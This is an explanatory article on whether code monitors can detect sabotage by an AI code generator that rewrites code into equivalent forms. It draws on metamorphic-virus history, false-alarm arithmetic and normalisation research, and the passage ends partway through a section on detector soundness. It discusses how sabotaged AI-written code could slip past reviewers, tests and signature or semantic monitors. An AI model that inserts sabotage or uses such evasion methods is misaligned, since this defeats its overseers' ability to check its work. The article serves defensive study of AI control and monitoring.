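# Can monitors catch sabotage when an AI can rewrite code into equivalent forms?

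## What a code monitor does and what equivalent code means

A code monitor is a program, an AI model or a person that inspects code, or watches it run, and flags or blocks what looks harmful. Antivirus scanners are monitors, and so are colleagues who review a change before it goes into a product. Increasingly, the code being inspected comes from a generator, an AI system that writes code. The concern then is sabotage, which is code that deliberately harms the task or its owner while appearing to do the work. An ordinary bug can do the same damage. For example, a check that skips the last item in a list could be accidental or deliberate, and its code may be identical in both cases.

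AI control is the study of how to keep a capable AI system in check through monitoring and intervention, even if the system may be working against its overseers. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes it among its research priorities.

A monitor that reads code can use only the text, and a generator can write code with the same behaviour in endlessly many ways. How well the monitor can still detect sabotage after such rewriting depends on what it checks for and how much it is shown.

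### Who reads AI-written code

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The paper also counts the comments that human reviewers left on pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had dropped to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. This drop is only suggestive, since longer changes may contain more lines that need no comment.

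Better evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which is some evidence that bugs did not become more common. It is much weaker evidence about sabotage, because developers only revert faults they have noticed.

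LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe in 2026, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reported that 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so benefits if review looks overwhelmed. But 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, so many teams presumably use both kinds of review. However, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Sabotaged code that appears to do its job would get past a reviewer who checks only the intent.

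### One sum, two texts

Syntax is how a program is written; semantics is what it does when it runs. The two come apart even in very small programs.

A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n can be written in two ways that share almost no text. The obvious version is a loop that starts a total at zero and adds each number in turn. The other version computes n(n+1)/2. This formula works because if you write the numbers in a row and then backwards underneath, each of the n columns adds up to n+1, so n(n+1) is twice the sum. For n = 100, the loop does a hundred additions and the second version computes 100 × 101 / 2, and both give 5,050.

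Suppose a company forbids this sum and enforces the ban with a monitor that searches for a loop that adds a counter to a total. The monitor finds the loop but misses the formula. Adding a second rule for the formula still misses (n² + n)/2. A broader rule that flags any multiplication followed by a halving catches every formula so far, but it also flags every program that computes the area of a triangle. Security engineers call a fixed pattern for recognising known harmful code a signature. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) points out that a more general signature catches more variations of an attack but causes more false alarms, a tradeoff security engineers have long known.

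Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, routinely rewrite code this way to make it faster, with no intent to hide anything. In *When compilers surprise you*, Godbolt (2025) gave two compilers the same loop, which added up the whole numbers below a limit v. GCC kept a loop but made it handle two numbers per pass. Clang replaced the loop with the formula v + (v−1)(v−2)/2 − 1, which simplifies to the correct answer, v(v−1)/2. The two pieces of machine code looked very different from each other and not much like the source, so an odd-looking variant is weak evidence of bad intent.

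Compilers can also remove differences between equivalent pieces of code. *You can't fool the optimiser* (Godbolt, 2025) shows several roundabout ways of adding x and y, including a routine that calls itself, that all compile to the same single instruction. The compiler first translates each routine into a simplified internal form, and in that form the routines are the same. This can help a monitor recognize equivalent code, but it doesn't always work. In a thread on the Rust language's user forum, *Why does Iterator::fold sometimes optimize to a closed-form formula*, one participant reported that the compiler replaces a summing loop with a formula when the condition is "i is less than n", but not when one added character changes it to "less than or equal to".

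### Equivalent for which inputs, and to which observer

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same results on every input considered, even if their code differs. They may still give different results on other inputs.

When n = −3, the loop adds nothing and returns 0, but the formula returns (−3)(−2)/2 = 3. The two programs are therefore equivalent for zero and the positive whole numbers, but not for all integers. This is why Clang's version checks that n is positive before using the formula.

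The loop and the formula can also return different results for large numbers, because a computer stores numbers in a fixed number of bits. In unsigned 32-bit arithmetic, anything past 4,294,967,295 wraps around to zero. For n = 65,536, the true sum is 2,147,516,416, which fits in 32 bits, and the loop returns it. The formula first multiplies 65,536 by 65,537. That product doesn't fit, so it wraps around, and halving the result gives 32,768.

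The two programs also differ in running time. When n is one billion, the loop needs a billion additions (if the compiler doesn't optimize it) and the formula needs three operations. An observer can tell the programs apart by timing them, even though their answers are identical. Whether this difference matters depends on the job. It matters in a control system, which fails if its correct answer comes too late.

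Programming language theorists have a strict definition of equivalent code, which goes back to James H. Morris. Two pieces of code are observationally equivalent if swapping one for the other inside any larger program never changes the result. Even this definition depends on what counts as a result. Most versions leave out running time, memory use and electricity use.

A sabotaged program must behave differently from the honest program it imitates, or it would do no harm. Many other sabotaged programs are equivalent to it because they do the same damage with different code, and a monitor that judged semantics would give them all the same verdict. To pass as honest, the sabotaged program only has to look equivalent to the honest one on whatever the monitor checks. For example, if a summing function is right for every 32-bit input except one, a million random tests would have about a 0.02%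 chance of hitting the bad input, so the function would almost certainly pass them all.

### Three questions a monitor might answer

People who ask whether code is harmful may mean different things, and a method that works well for one meaning can be useless for another.

- Is this a variant of known harmful code? The monitor needs a sample to compare against.
- Does this program do a specified harmful thing? The monitor needs a description of the harm, such as "sends the customer database to an outside address", and no sample.
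- Does it do what was asked and nothing else? The monitor needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do.

Virus scanners developed around the question of whether a program is a variant of a known virus. To answer it, a scanner compares the program with a sample of that virus. A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole body in each generation to make this comparison fail.

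In principle, checking for a specified harm doesn't rely on samples, because every variant of a program that leaks the database also leaks it. But the monitor must then work out what the program does. This problem is undecidable in general, which means no algorithm can solve it correctly for every input. Someone must also have thought of the harm in advance.

The question about the task is the widest. Singapore AISI asks it about whole AI systems under the heading of verification: "Does the system meet its specification". Sabotage by a generator usually falls under this question because the generator writes new code for one particular codebase, so there may be no earlier sample to compare it with, and often there is no forbidden act to detect. For example, a clean-up script that should delete records after thirty days might delete them after twenty. Deleting records is its job, and twenty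 days would be correct in some other company's script. Only someone who knows what the owner wanted can see the harm, and owners rarely write down their requirements in full.

Anomaly detection needs neither a sample nor a specification, because it treats whatever is unusual as suspect. Axelsson noted that it can detect attacks nobody has seen before, but that an attacker may gradually train the system to classify the attack as normal. Another problem with using it on code is that unusual code and harmful code overlap so little. Clang's summing instructions are harmless but very unusual, and the harmful script with the number twenty in it is not unusual at all.

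### Rare sabotage and the cost of false alarms

Whichever question a monitor addresses, it can flag harmless code (a false positive) or miss harmful code (a false negative). If sabotage is rare, even small error rates can make the monitor hard to use.

Suppose a company receives 100,000 code changes, 10 of which contain sabotage. The monitor catches 90% of the sabotaged changes and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

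| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged (10) | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless (99,990) | about 1,000 | about 98,990 |

Of roughly 1,009 flags, 9 are correct. That is less than one in a hundred, even though most people would describe the monitor as at least 90% accurate. The monitor also misses one sabotaged change. If an engineer needs half an hour to review each flag, reviewing all of them takes about 500 hours, or three months of one person's working time.

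Raising the catch rate hardly helps, because a monitor that caught all 10 sabotaged changes would still be right in only 10 of its 1,010 flags. Cutting false positives helps much more. With one wrong flag per 10,000 harmless changes instead of one per 100, the company gets 9 correct flags and about 10 false ones. Axelsson reached the same conclusion about break-ins to computer networks. In a hypothetical system with a million log entries and two intrusions a day, even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson took studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships to suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, though no one had run such experiments in computer security at the time. The finding may not carry over to an AI reviewer,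 which does not get bored the way a night-shift operator does, but somebody still has to decide what to do with a thousand flags.

One remedy is to have a second monitor check only what the first one flagged. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, about 8 correct flags and 10 false ones remain. But two monitors that read the same text in the same way will tend to wrongly flag the same triangle-area program and miss the same disguised sabotage. The arrangement that 47% of LeadDev's respondents described is worse, because the reviewer may overlook the same problems as the author or share the author's aims.

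The 10 in 100,000 is an invented number, and nobody knows the true one. The 90% is just as doubtful, because a catch rate holds only for the kind of sabotage used to measure it. Axelsson reviewed a large test of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The detectors relied on signatures of known attacks, and their detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to them. Their false alarms did not rise correspondingly, but Axelsson suspected that this was only because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless traffic.

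## Metamorphic viruses and the scanners that looked for them

Virus writers were rewriting code to get past monitors long before language models existed. *Hunting for Metamorphic* (Ször and Ferrie, 2001) describes their methods and how well scanners kept up. Ször and Ferrie worked at the antivirus company Symantec and wrote for others in the industry, and they were frank about what the products of the time missed.

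Scanners were by far the most popular antivirus products at the time. Their basic method, signature scanning, was to search every file for runs of bytes that an analyst had picked from a sample of a virus and hoped would occur in no ordinary program. This only works if something in the virus stays the same from copy to copy, so virus writers mostly disguised their viruses by repeatedly finding the part that stayed the same and changing it.

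### Encrypted, oligomorphic and polymorphic viruses

Cascade, a virus for Microsoft's old DOS system, was one of the first to encrypt itself. Most of its code was stored scrambled and could not run in that form, so every copy began with a short routine, the decryptor, that unscrambled the rest. The decryptor was the same in every copy, so scanners looked for it. A match did not show exactly which virus was present, but the antivirus product could then decrypt the body to identify it.

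Oligomorphic viruses vary the decryptor within limits. Win95/Memorial, which infects Windows 95, could build 96 different decryptor patterns. An antivirus company could in theory have stored a signature for each pattern, but most products decrypted the virus body and searched that instead, because it was the same in every copy. Ször and Ferrie still found that some of the products they tested missed some copies of Memorial. They blamed incomplete analysis, because some decryptors go unnoticed unless someone studies such a virus in full detail.

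Polymorphic viruses can produce a practically endless supply of decryptors. The best-known early case was the Dark Avenger Mutation Engine (MtE), a ready-made component that gave DOS viruses this ability. When the researcher Vesselin Bontchev tested scanners against it, most missed some of the infected files, occasionally as many as 10%. Because viruses copy themselves, if the owner replaces only the detected files from backups, the missed copies go on infecting. Ször and Ferrie warned that eventually every file on the machine could be infected without the scanner detecting any of them. Sabotage in a company's codebase doesn't normally copy itself, so a 10% miss rate would not grow in this way unless the generator received feedback on which of its changes had passed and wrote more like them.

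The virus body stayed the same under all these decryptors. While a polymorphic virus runs, its decrypted body is in memory at some point, and a scanner that takes a snapshot then can detect it with an ordinary signature. By 2001 most antivirus products could do this, and Ször and Ferrie reported that most people in the field found polymorphic viruses boring.

A metamorphic virus needs no decryptor and has no constant body for a scanner to find, either in the file or in memory. The virus researcher Igor Muttik defined metamorphic viruses as "body-polymorphics".

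### What changed in Regswap, Evol, Zperm and Zmist

Metamorphic viruses differed a great deal in how much they changed, and signatures coped with some of them quite well.

Win95/Regswap, from December 1998, used different registers in each generation and left the rest of its code unchanged. Registers are a processor's few small storage slots, and often one will do as well as another. In one generation, the instruction that loads the number 4 into a register consists of the bytes BF 04 00 00 00, and in another it consists of BB 04 00 00 00. A signature that includes the BF misses the second version. But signatures can contain wildcards, which are positions that match anything, and a signature that accepts any half-byte after the B matches both versions. Some products did not support wildcards, and their makers might need weeks or months to ship a special detection routine.

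Win32/Ghost, discovered in May 2000, shuffled the order of its subroutines, the blocks that make up a program. The older BadBoy family had done the same with eight blocks, which can be arranged in 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 = 40,320 orders. Ghost had ten blocks and so 3,628,800 possible orders. The number of orders hardly matters for detection, because shuffling leaves the inside of each block unchanged, and a signature taken from inside one block matches every order.

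Win32/Evol appeared two months later and was harder to detect. It replaced instructions with longer sequences that had the same effect and inserted useless instructions in between. At first, analysts could still look for certain distinctive numbers in its code. In later generations, it replaced those numbers with small calculations that produced them when the virus ran. Signatures based on the numbers, even with wildcards, found nothing beyond the third generation.

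The Win95/Zperm family, also from 2000, scattered its instructions around and connected them with jumps, which tell the processor to continue somewhere else. The core instructions always ran in the same order, but a scanner reading the file from top to bottom found them in a different arrangement in each copy, mixed with useless ones. Zperm also replaced some instructions with equivalents, such as a different way of setting a register to zero. Ször and Ferrie put the number of possible forms at n! or more for n core instructions, which is over two quintillion for twenty instructions. The count matters here, unlike with Ghost, because Zperm had no large unchanged block to take a signature from. Ször and Ferrie concluded that no search string could find it in files or in memory.

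Win95/Zmist, from early 2001, hid its position as well as its form. It took apart the program it was infecting, moved the pieces to make room for itself, and rebuilt everything as one stream of instructions. It left the program's entry point, an obvious place to look, unchanged. Ször and Ferrie were surprised that none of the rebuilt programs crashed in their test infections, and even a human analyst needed some time to find the virus in an infected file. Hiding this way also meant that the virus never ran in some files, because the program never reached the point where the virus had inserted itself.

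About one time in ten, Zmist only inserted jumps throughout a program and left no virus in it, so a scanner that flagged the jumps would also flag uninfected files.

### The virus that rewrote its own source

All these viruses changed their machine code, which is difficult to do without breaking it. Win32/Apparition carried its own source code and changed that instead. When it found a compiler on an infected machine, it added or removed meaningless code in the source and compiled the result, producing a copy that looked completely different. Ször and Ferrie thought source code was much simpler to vary than machine code. Apparition never became a major problem, but they considered its method more dangerous on Linux, where a C compiler commonly comes with the system.

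It is still the nearest precedent for a code-writing AI. Such an AI also works on source code and leaves the machine code to a compiler, so its variants don't need the risky patching that Zmist did. A small change in the source can also change much of the compiled program. *The Polymorphism Maze* (Vitale, Aonzo and colleagues) cites earlier work in which slightly different compiler settings changed anything from almost nothing to large parts of the finished program.

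Apparition padded a fixed source, so every copy contained the same program under the padding. A language model can change the program itself, for example by replacing a loop with a formula, and the two versions may then have almost no instructions in common.

Viruses also had to carry the code that rewrote them. In *Striking Similarities*, Perriot, Ferrie and Ször (2002) analysed W32/Simile, a virus of about 14,000 lines, and found that roughly 90% of it did the rewriting. Virus Bulletin's *As complex as Euler's formula* (2002) reported that by June 2002 Simile could infect Linux programs as well as Windows ones. The rewriting code gave analysts something to study and the virus more ways to fail. In tests Simile accidentally destroyed some files, which Perriot and colleagues attributed to its extreme complexity. An AI generator runs separately from the code it produces, so that code contains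 no rewriting machinery.

Reviewers of AI-written code have an advantage that antivirus companies lacked. They normally see the source and can send back anything padded or needlessly roundabout, whereas antivirus companies had to tolerate whatever strange but harmless programs their customers ran.

### What scanners looked for instead

When signatures failed, a scanner could examine the shape of a file instead of its code. Encrypted copies of Zmist needed memory to decrypt themselves, so when Zmist added one to a program, it increased the memory the program reserved for data by at least 32 kilobytes. The data stored in the file stayed the same size, and a scanner can flag files with this gap between reserved memory and stored data. Ször and Ferrie called this geometric detection, or the "shape heuristic", and warned of false positives, because harmless compressed programs can show the same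 gap. Many viruses also mark infected files to avoid infecting them twice. Checking for this mark as well reduces false positives, but Ször and Ferrie judged that it never eliminates them. The method presumably also missed some infections, because by their account at least one in nine infected files contained an unencrypted copy of Zmist, which didn't need the extra memory.

Another option was disassembly, which means splitting a program's bytes into separate instructions before searching. This prevents a kind of false match that simple signature scanners produce. Many viruses contain an instruction, with the bytes 66 3D 4D 5A, that checks for the letters at the start of every Windows program file. The same four bytes can appear in a clean program as part of a number inside a longer, unrelated instruction. A plain search would match them there, but disassembly shows that the program has no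 such instruction.

Scanners combined disassembly with a state machine, a small program that tracks its position in an expected sequence. When a virus pads its code with junk, the state machine skips the junk and moves forward one step each time it finds the next core instruction. This was enough to catch Win95/Puron, which always ran the same instructions in the same order with only junk and jumps in between. A review in the magazine Virus Bulletin (2006) described a faster version that also stores a list of the instructions a virus can contain. The scanner stops checking a file as soon as it finds an instruction that isn't on the list, so it spends little time on most clean files. But a state machine still expects particular instructions, so someone has to list every substitute the virus might use. For Zmist and Simile, the reviewer recommended adding an emulator.

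An emulator is a program that imitates a processor, so that suspicious code can run without escaping. Scanners had used emulators to make polymorphic viruses decrypt themselves. Against metamorphic viruses, the emulator instead stops at chosen points, called breakpoints, and the scanner examines what the code has computed by then. This shifts the check from how the code is written to what it does at a particular moment. ACG, a metamorphic virus from the DOS era, kept changing the instructions that led to its requests to the operating system. But in one class of ACG viruses, two registers always held the same values at one of these requests. Evol could be caught in a similar way, because its hidden numbers had to be in memory just before the virus used them, and a scanner that stopped there could read them.

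In practice, emulation missed a good deal. ACG appeared regularly in the magazine's product tests, and according to Ször and Ferrie, most scanners still missed it from time to time. An emulator also has limited time for each file, and one virus, Win95/Bistro, could use up that time by starting with millions of rounds of pointless work. Emulators can try to recognise and skip such loops, but according to the 2006 review, this causes false positives. By 2001 it was feasible for a scanner to imitate DOS well, but not all of Windows, and a virus can detect the difference or act only under certain conditions, such as on weekdays. Some copies of Simile quit depending on a random value, so an emulator that ran one of them detected nothing wrong.

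Ször and Ferrie estimated that detecting a single difficult virus, even one that existed only in researchers' collections, could also slow scanning on customers' computers by 5–15%. Ten such viruses at 5% each would make a scan take 50% longer.

Stamp's *Hunting for Metamorphic Engines* compared viruses from several virus-making kits and found that the kits varied widely in how different they made their copies. But even the most thoroughly changed viruses were easy to tell from normal code. Looking for code that differs from ordinary programs will probably help less with language models, because they learn to write code from such programs.

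### Recovering the essential instructions

Ször and Ferrie believed that clues were not enough for perfect detection of a metamorphic virus, and that a scanner must be able to regenerate the virus's essential instructions from the infected file. Suppose a virus needs 500 instructions to do its work and one copy contains 3,000. The scanner has to follow the jumps, remove instructions that have no effect and convert each substitute back to a standard form, until only the 500 are left. It can then compare those with a known sample.

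The reasoning is that everything else about an infected file is a by-product, which a clean program may happen to share or some copies of the virus may lack. Ször and Ferrie did not prove this, but they noted that products which relied on shortcuts often raised an unacceptable number of false alarms. Their own method for ACG was arguably a shortcut as well, since it checked only a few values in the virus. The claim therefore applies to perfect detection, and a shortcut may be good enough for one particular virus.

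The claim also assumes that all copies share a set of essential instructions. Zperm's copies more or less did, but the loop and the formula that both add up the numbers from 1 to n don't, so removing junk code would never turn one into the other. To match them, a monitor has to work out what each one computes.

It is also hard to know when a scanner is good enough. Perriot and colleagues thought it very difficult to reach 100% accuracy by testing alone against an engine as powerful as Simile's, and they called in-depth analysis of the virus code essential. The next copy may take a form that none of the test files had. Human experts could not always tell quickly whether a sample was variant A, variant C or something new. Testing a monitor on a collection of rewritten sabotage has the same problem, and it is worse with a language model because nobody has a readable list of the ways it can rewrite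 code.

Lakhotia, Kapoor and Kumar (2004), in *Are Metamorphic Viruses Really Invincible?*, found that metamorphic viruses are limited by the need to analyse their own code. Such a virus has to rewrite code that it has already rewritten, so it cannot use any trick that would defeat its own analysis. A scanner can use whatever method the virus uses to read itself, and might even run the virus's changes in reverse. However, the antivirus company first needs a sample to find out what the method is. In the second part of the article, from January 2005, Lakhotia and colleagues no longer counted the virus Evol as a major threat, because most scanners could catch it.

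This is a good argument about viruses, but it doesn't apply to AI generators, because a language model never has to analyze its own disguised code. It can write each variant from a description of the task or from a clean original stored elsewhere.

### How common metamorphic viruses became

Ször and Ferrie expected metamorphic viruses to be one of the great challenges of the decade, but they hardly appear in the best available count, the prevalence tables of the magazine Virus Bulletin. The magazine compiled these from confirmed reports, both its own and those that companies passed on. Its table for 2001 has about a hundred names and includes viruses with 0.01% of reports or less, but Regswap, Ghost, Evol, Zperm, Bistro, Zmist and Apparition are all missing. SirCam, an e-mail worm, comes first with 32.47%, and Hybris is second with 11.52%. Hybris could load new components, and its makers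 had written one for metamorphic infection, but Ször and Ferrie knew of no case where that component had turned up outside testing.

A table of confirmed reports cannot include viruses that nobody noticed, but researchers had samples of all seven viruses missing from it by then, so a large outbreak of any of them would probably have shown up. Simile spread a little further the following year. Some large companies in Spain sent in samples, which Perriot and colleagues took as a sign of a minor outbreak. Venkatachalam and Stamp later wrote in *Detecting Undetectable Metamorphic Viruses* that relatively few metamorphic viruses had appeared in the wild and that none had proved particularly difficult to deal with in practice.

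Not all scanners could reliably detect viruses that changed their form. Ham (2005), in *Windows NT*, tested 28 antivirus products. FortiClient caught every file in the set of viruses then in circulation but only 61.57% of a set of polymorphic ones, while NOD32 and Dr.Web caught all of both. A product could therefore protect customers well against the viruses they were likely to meet and still miss many polymorphic ones. The new additions to the circulating set were all worms that never changed their form, and Ham remarked that viruses that infect other files no longer appeared in the wild.

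Attackers had apparently found that they did not need elaborate disguises. Ször and Ferrie reckoned that a new polymorphic virus took its writer weeks or months and often had too many bugs to spread, while a researcher might need only minutes or days to detect it. Mass-mailing worms could be made with little more than cutting and pasting. In *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!*, Marx and Dessmann (2007) wrote that viruses and worms had "almost died out" and that Trojan horses had replaced them. Trojan horses are harmful programs that pose as useful ones and do not copy themselves.

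Malware still varies a great deal, but mostly by simpler means than metamorphism. Vitale and colleagues compared 66,160 harmful Windows files from 743 families, most of them collected in 2021 and 2022. They confirmed only 20 families as viruses that infect other files. Between 24% and 84% of the files were packed (compressed or encrypted until they run), depending on how packing was measured. About a quarter of all the files became identical to at least one other file once the researchers removed the extra data at the end.

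## Reducing rewritten code to a standard form or to its meaning

Ször and Ferrie wanted scanners to strip a metamorphic virus down to its essential instructions. Normalisation attempts this systematically. A program called a normaliser rewrites code into a standard form, so that many variants become the same text and one ordinary signature matches them all. Semantic detectors instead compare what programs do when they run.

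### Two snippets that become "return 7"

Normalisers borrow many of their steps from compilers. These two pieces of code have no line in common:

```
a = 3
b = a + 4
return b
```

```
x = 10
y = x * 2
z = 14 / 2
if 1 > 2:
    z = 0
return z
```

In the first snippet, a is always 3, so the normaliser replaces it with 3 and the second line becomes b = 3 + 4. Constant folding, which means doing arithmetic in advance, turns this into b = 7, and the last line becomes "return 7". Nothing uses a or b any more, so dead-code removal deletes the lines that set them.

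In the second snippet, constant folding turns 14 / 2 into 7 and 1 > 2 into "false". The line under the condition can never run, so the normaliser deletes it. Now z is always 7, so the last line becomes "return 7" and the remaining lines are no longer needed. If the normaliser processed z before deleting the line that never runs, it would find two possible values and could not replace z with a constant. It therefore has to repeat its steps until nothing changes.

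Each step also needs a justification. The normaliser may delete `x = 10` only if nothing later reads x, and in a large program, distant code might read it through an address calculated at run time. If the normaliser keeps the line whenever it can't rule this out, the variants stay different, but if it deletes the line anyway, it may remove something the program needs.

*Defeating polymorphism through code optimization* (Perriot, 2003) proposed using such compiler techniques against Zmist and Simile, either before emulation or instead of it. Besides folding and dead-code removal, it included copy propagation, which replaces a copied variable with the original, and code motion, which moves calculations to a different place in the program. Perriot considered these techniques powerful against both viruses. But compiler writers want fast code and don't need equivalent programs to come out identical.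 *Normalizing Metamorphic Malware Using Term Rewriting* (Walenstein, Mathur and colleagues, 2006) pointed out that compiler techniques therefore don't guarantee a single form, and that a malware author who knows the techniques can work around them.

### Putting statements in a fixed order

Removing useless code does nothing about useful statements that can go in either order. Lakhotia and Mohammed (2004), in *Imposing Order on Program Statements to Assist Anti-Virus Scanners*, wrote a normaliser for this problem. It works on source code in the language C. A small example shows the method:

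| Version A | Version B |
|---|---|
| width = 3 | q = 5 |
| height = 5 | p = 3 |
| area = width * height | r = p * q |

The normaliser first groups the statements into layers. Statements that depend on no other statement go into the first layer, those that depend on the first layer go into the second, and so on. The layers have to stay in order, but statements within a layer can go in any order, so the normaliser sorts them alphabetically. Variable names must not affect the sorting, so it treats every name as the letter I while sorting. In both versions, the first layer contains "I=3" and "I=5", and "I=3" comes first. The normaliser then renames the variables by position, and both versions become V1 = 3, V2 = 5, V3 = V1 * V2.

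Two statements can tie, as when x = 0 and y = 0 both become "I=0". The normaliser then makes up to five more comparisons, such as how many later statements use each variable. If none of these breaks the tie, the order stays arbitrary.

Lakhotia and Mohammed tested the prototype on five ordinary C systems and no viruses. On average, the share of statements that could change places fell from 55% to 6%. Their headline result is a fall in the number of possible orderings from 10¹⁸³ to 10²⁰. Those two figures match the averages over the five systems, but the results vary so much that a single system accounts for nearly all of each average. Before normalisation, that system is SNNS, a neural network simulator, and afterwards it is Cook, a tool for building software.

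| System | Possible orderings before | Possible orderings after |
|---|---|---|
| Bison | 1.8 × 10⁶¹ | 8.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cook | 2.8 × 10⁴⁷ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| SNNS | 1.4 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁶ |
| Fractal | 9.1 × 10⁸⁸ | 6.6 × 10⁸ |
| Computer Vision | 1.3 × 10¹¹³ | 203 |

The figure of 10²⁰ signatures probably overstates the difficulty, as with Ghost's shuffled subroutines. No scanner could store that many, but if only 6% of the statements can still move, an analyst can often take a signature from a stretch of code that contains none of those statements.

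Lakhotia and Mohammed called their test systems a best case because virus code, unlike those systems, is obfuscated (deliberately hard to read) from the start. Source code from an AI generator is normally closer to this best case, but the prototype handled only reordering and renaming. It could not even undo a change from p * q to q * p in the finished text, although the full method covers that change.

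### Rules that stop, and rules that agree

Lakhotia and Mohammed left open which order of steps a normaliser should use to bring all variants to the same form. Walenstein and colleagues found an answer for viruses that replace instructions with equivalent ones or insert useless ones. They used term rewriting, the mathematical study of replacing parts of an expression according to fixed rules. A program is in normal form when no more rules apply to it.

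The rules must terminate, meaning that applying them always comes to an end. If one rule turns "add 2" into "add 1, add 1" and another turns it back, the normaliser runs forever. Walenstein and colleagues prevented this by making every rule replace longer code with shorter code, since code cannot keep getting shorter indefinitely, and by using a kind of alphabetical order to settle ties.

The rules must also be confluent, which means that the result doesn't depend on the order in which the normaliser applies them. Suppose a normaliser has two rules, both of them correct:

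- "add 1, subtract 1" becomes nothing.
- "subtract 1, add 2" becomes "add 1".

The first rule reduces the program "add 1, subtract 1, add 2" to "add 2", while the second reduces it to "add 1, add 1". Neither rule applies to either result, so the program has two normal forms, and a signature for one won't match the other.

The conflict arises because both rules use the "subtract 1" in the middle. A standard repair, the Knuth–Bendix completion procedure, adds a rule that rewrites one result as the other. In this case, the rule turns "add 1, add 1" into "add 2". The new rule overlaps with the old ones, which creates new conflicts that require more rules. For some sets of rules this process never ends, but in this example it stops at six rules, which give the same result in whatever order they are applied.

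If the normaliser's rules terminate, are confluent and connect exactly the same programs as the virus's own rules do, the normaliser reduces every variant of that virus, and no other program, to a single form.

Running the virus's rules backwards would not achieve this. Walenstein and colleagues found that two of Evol's rules can produce the same sequence of instructions, so the sequence alone doesn't determine which rule a normaliser should undo. Undoing the wrong one can change what the program does.

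### The normaliser for Evol

To build a normaliser for the Evol virus, Walenstein and colleagues read its code, sometimes following it in a debugger, and wrote down the rules it uses to rewrite itself. They found 55 rules, and all but five overlapped with others. They conservatively estimated that their starting copy of the virus could produce at least 10⁶⁸⁶ variants in the next generation.

Some of the rules are correct only if the program no longer needs the value in a certain register. This is difficult to check, and the prototype did not check it. It applied the rules that are always correct first, and used the others only when none of those matched.

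Walenstein and colleagues tested two versions of the normaliser on 26 variants from six generations. The first version used the 55 rules unchanged. It cut the sixth-generation variants, which had grown to an average of 8,455 lines, to an average of 2,204, and more than 98% of those lines matched the normal form of the original. The match was perfect in the second generation, but by the sixth an average of 37 lines differed. For the second version, they added rules by hand to remove the conflicts, and all 26 variants then came out as the same 2,166-line program. The sixth-generation variants took about 11 seconds each, which is slow for a scanner, though nobody had tried to make the prototype fast.

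Because the prototype skipped the register checks, it rewrote two or three places in the code incorrectly. Walenstein and colleagues thought it very unlikely that a harmless program would differ from Evol in only those few lines. This is plausible, but they didn't run the normaliser on any harmless programs.

The method also requires someone to first obtain the virus and work out its rewriting rules. Walenstein and colleagues thought this was acceptable because few people could write good rewriting engines and virus writers tended to reuse them. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for how a language model rewrites code.

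### Matching what code does

In 2005, Mihai Christodorescu and colleagues published a detector that checks programs against behaviour templates, which are short pieces of code with placeholders instead of particular registers and numbers. One template might be "take the value in A, add some constant, and store the result in B". A program matches if part of it has this effect for some choice of A, B and the constant. Renaming registers doesn't prevent a match, and neither does inserting unrelated instructions that leave the relevant values alone, so one template can cover many variants. Walenstein and colleagues regarded this as a more capable form of pattern matching, which a scanner could combine with normalisation.

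Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues went further in *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* (2007, extended in 2008) and compared programs by their execution traces. A trace is the sequence of states a program passes through, and each state consists of the next command and the contents of memory. Different commands can have the same effect on memory, so the researchers discarded the commands and kept the memory contents.

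Their example is a loop that subtracts 1 from X, multiplies F by the new X, and repeats this until X is 1. If X starts at 4 and F at 1, the pair (X, F) goes through (4, 1), (3, 1), (3, 3), (2, 3), (2, 6) and (1, 6). The disguised version also doubles F and then subtracts the old F, and it multiplies X by 1. These extra steps change nothing, so if the comparison ignores repeated states, the two versions have the same trace.

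Dalla Preda and colleagues describe this loop as computing the factorial of X, but when X is 4 it ends at 6 instead of 24, because it subtracts before it multiplies. The trace comparison correctly shows that the two versions are equivalent, but it can't show that both give the wrong answer. A monitor that checks new code against an older version has the same weakness if the older version was already sabotaged.

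A detector recognises more variants of a program when it discards more of the trace. In the earlier example of two programs that add up the numbers from 1 to n, the loop's running total for n = 4 goes 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, while the formula produces 20 and then 10. A detector that compares every intermediate value won't match the two programs, but one that compares only the input and the final result will. Discarding more of the trace also makes a detector flag more harmless programs, and a detector that discards all of it flags every program as infected with every virus.

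### Sound and complete for which disguises?

Dalla Preda and colleagues used their framework to prove which disguises a detector can handle. They wrote D(P, M) = 1 when detector D reports that program P contains the malware M, and O(M) for the malware after it has gone through disguise O. They then defined two properties:

- D is complete for O if D(P, M) = 1 whenever P contains O(M). In other words, there are no false negatives for this disguise.
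- D is sound for O if P contains O(M) whenever D(P, M) = 1. In other words, there are no false positives.

A detector is complete for a class of disguises if it catches the malware under every disguise in the class. It is sound if it reports the malware only when the program contains it under at least one of those disguises. Leaving the malware undisguised counts as one of the disguises.

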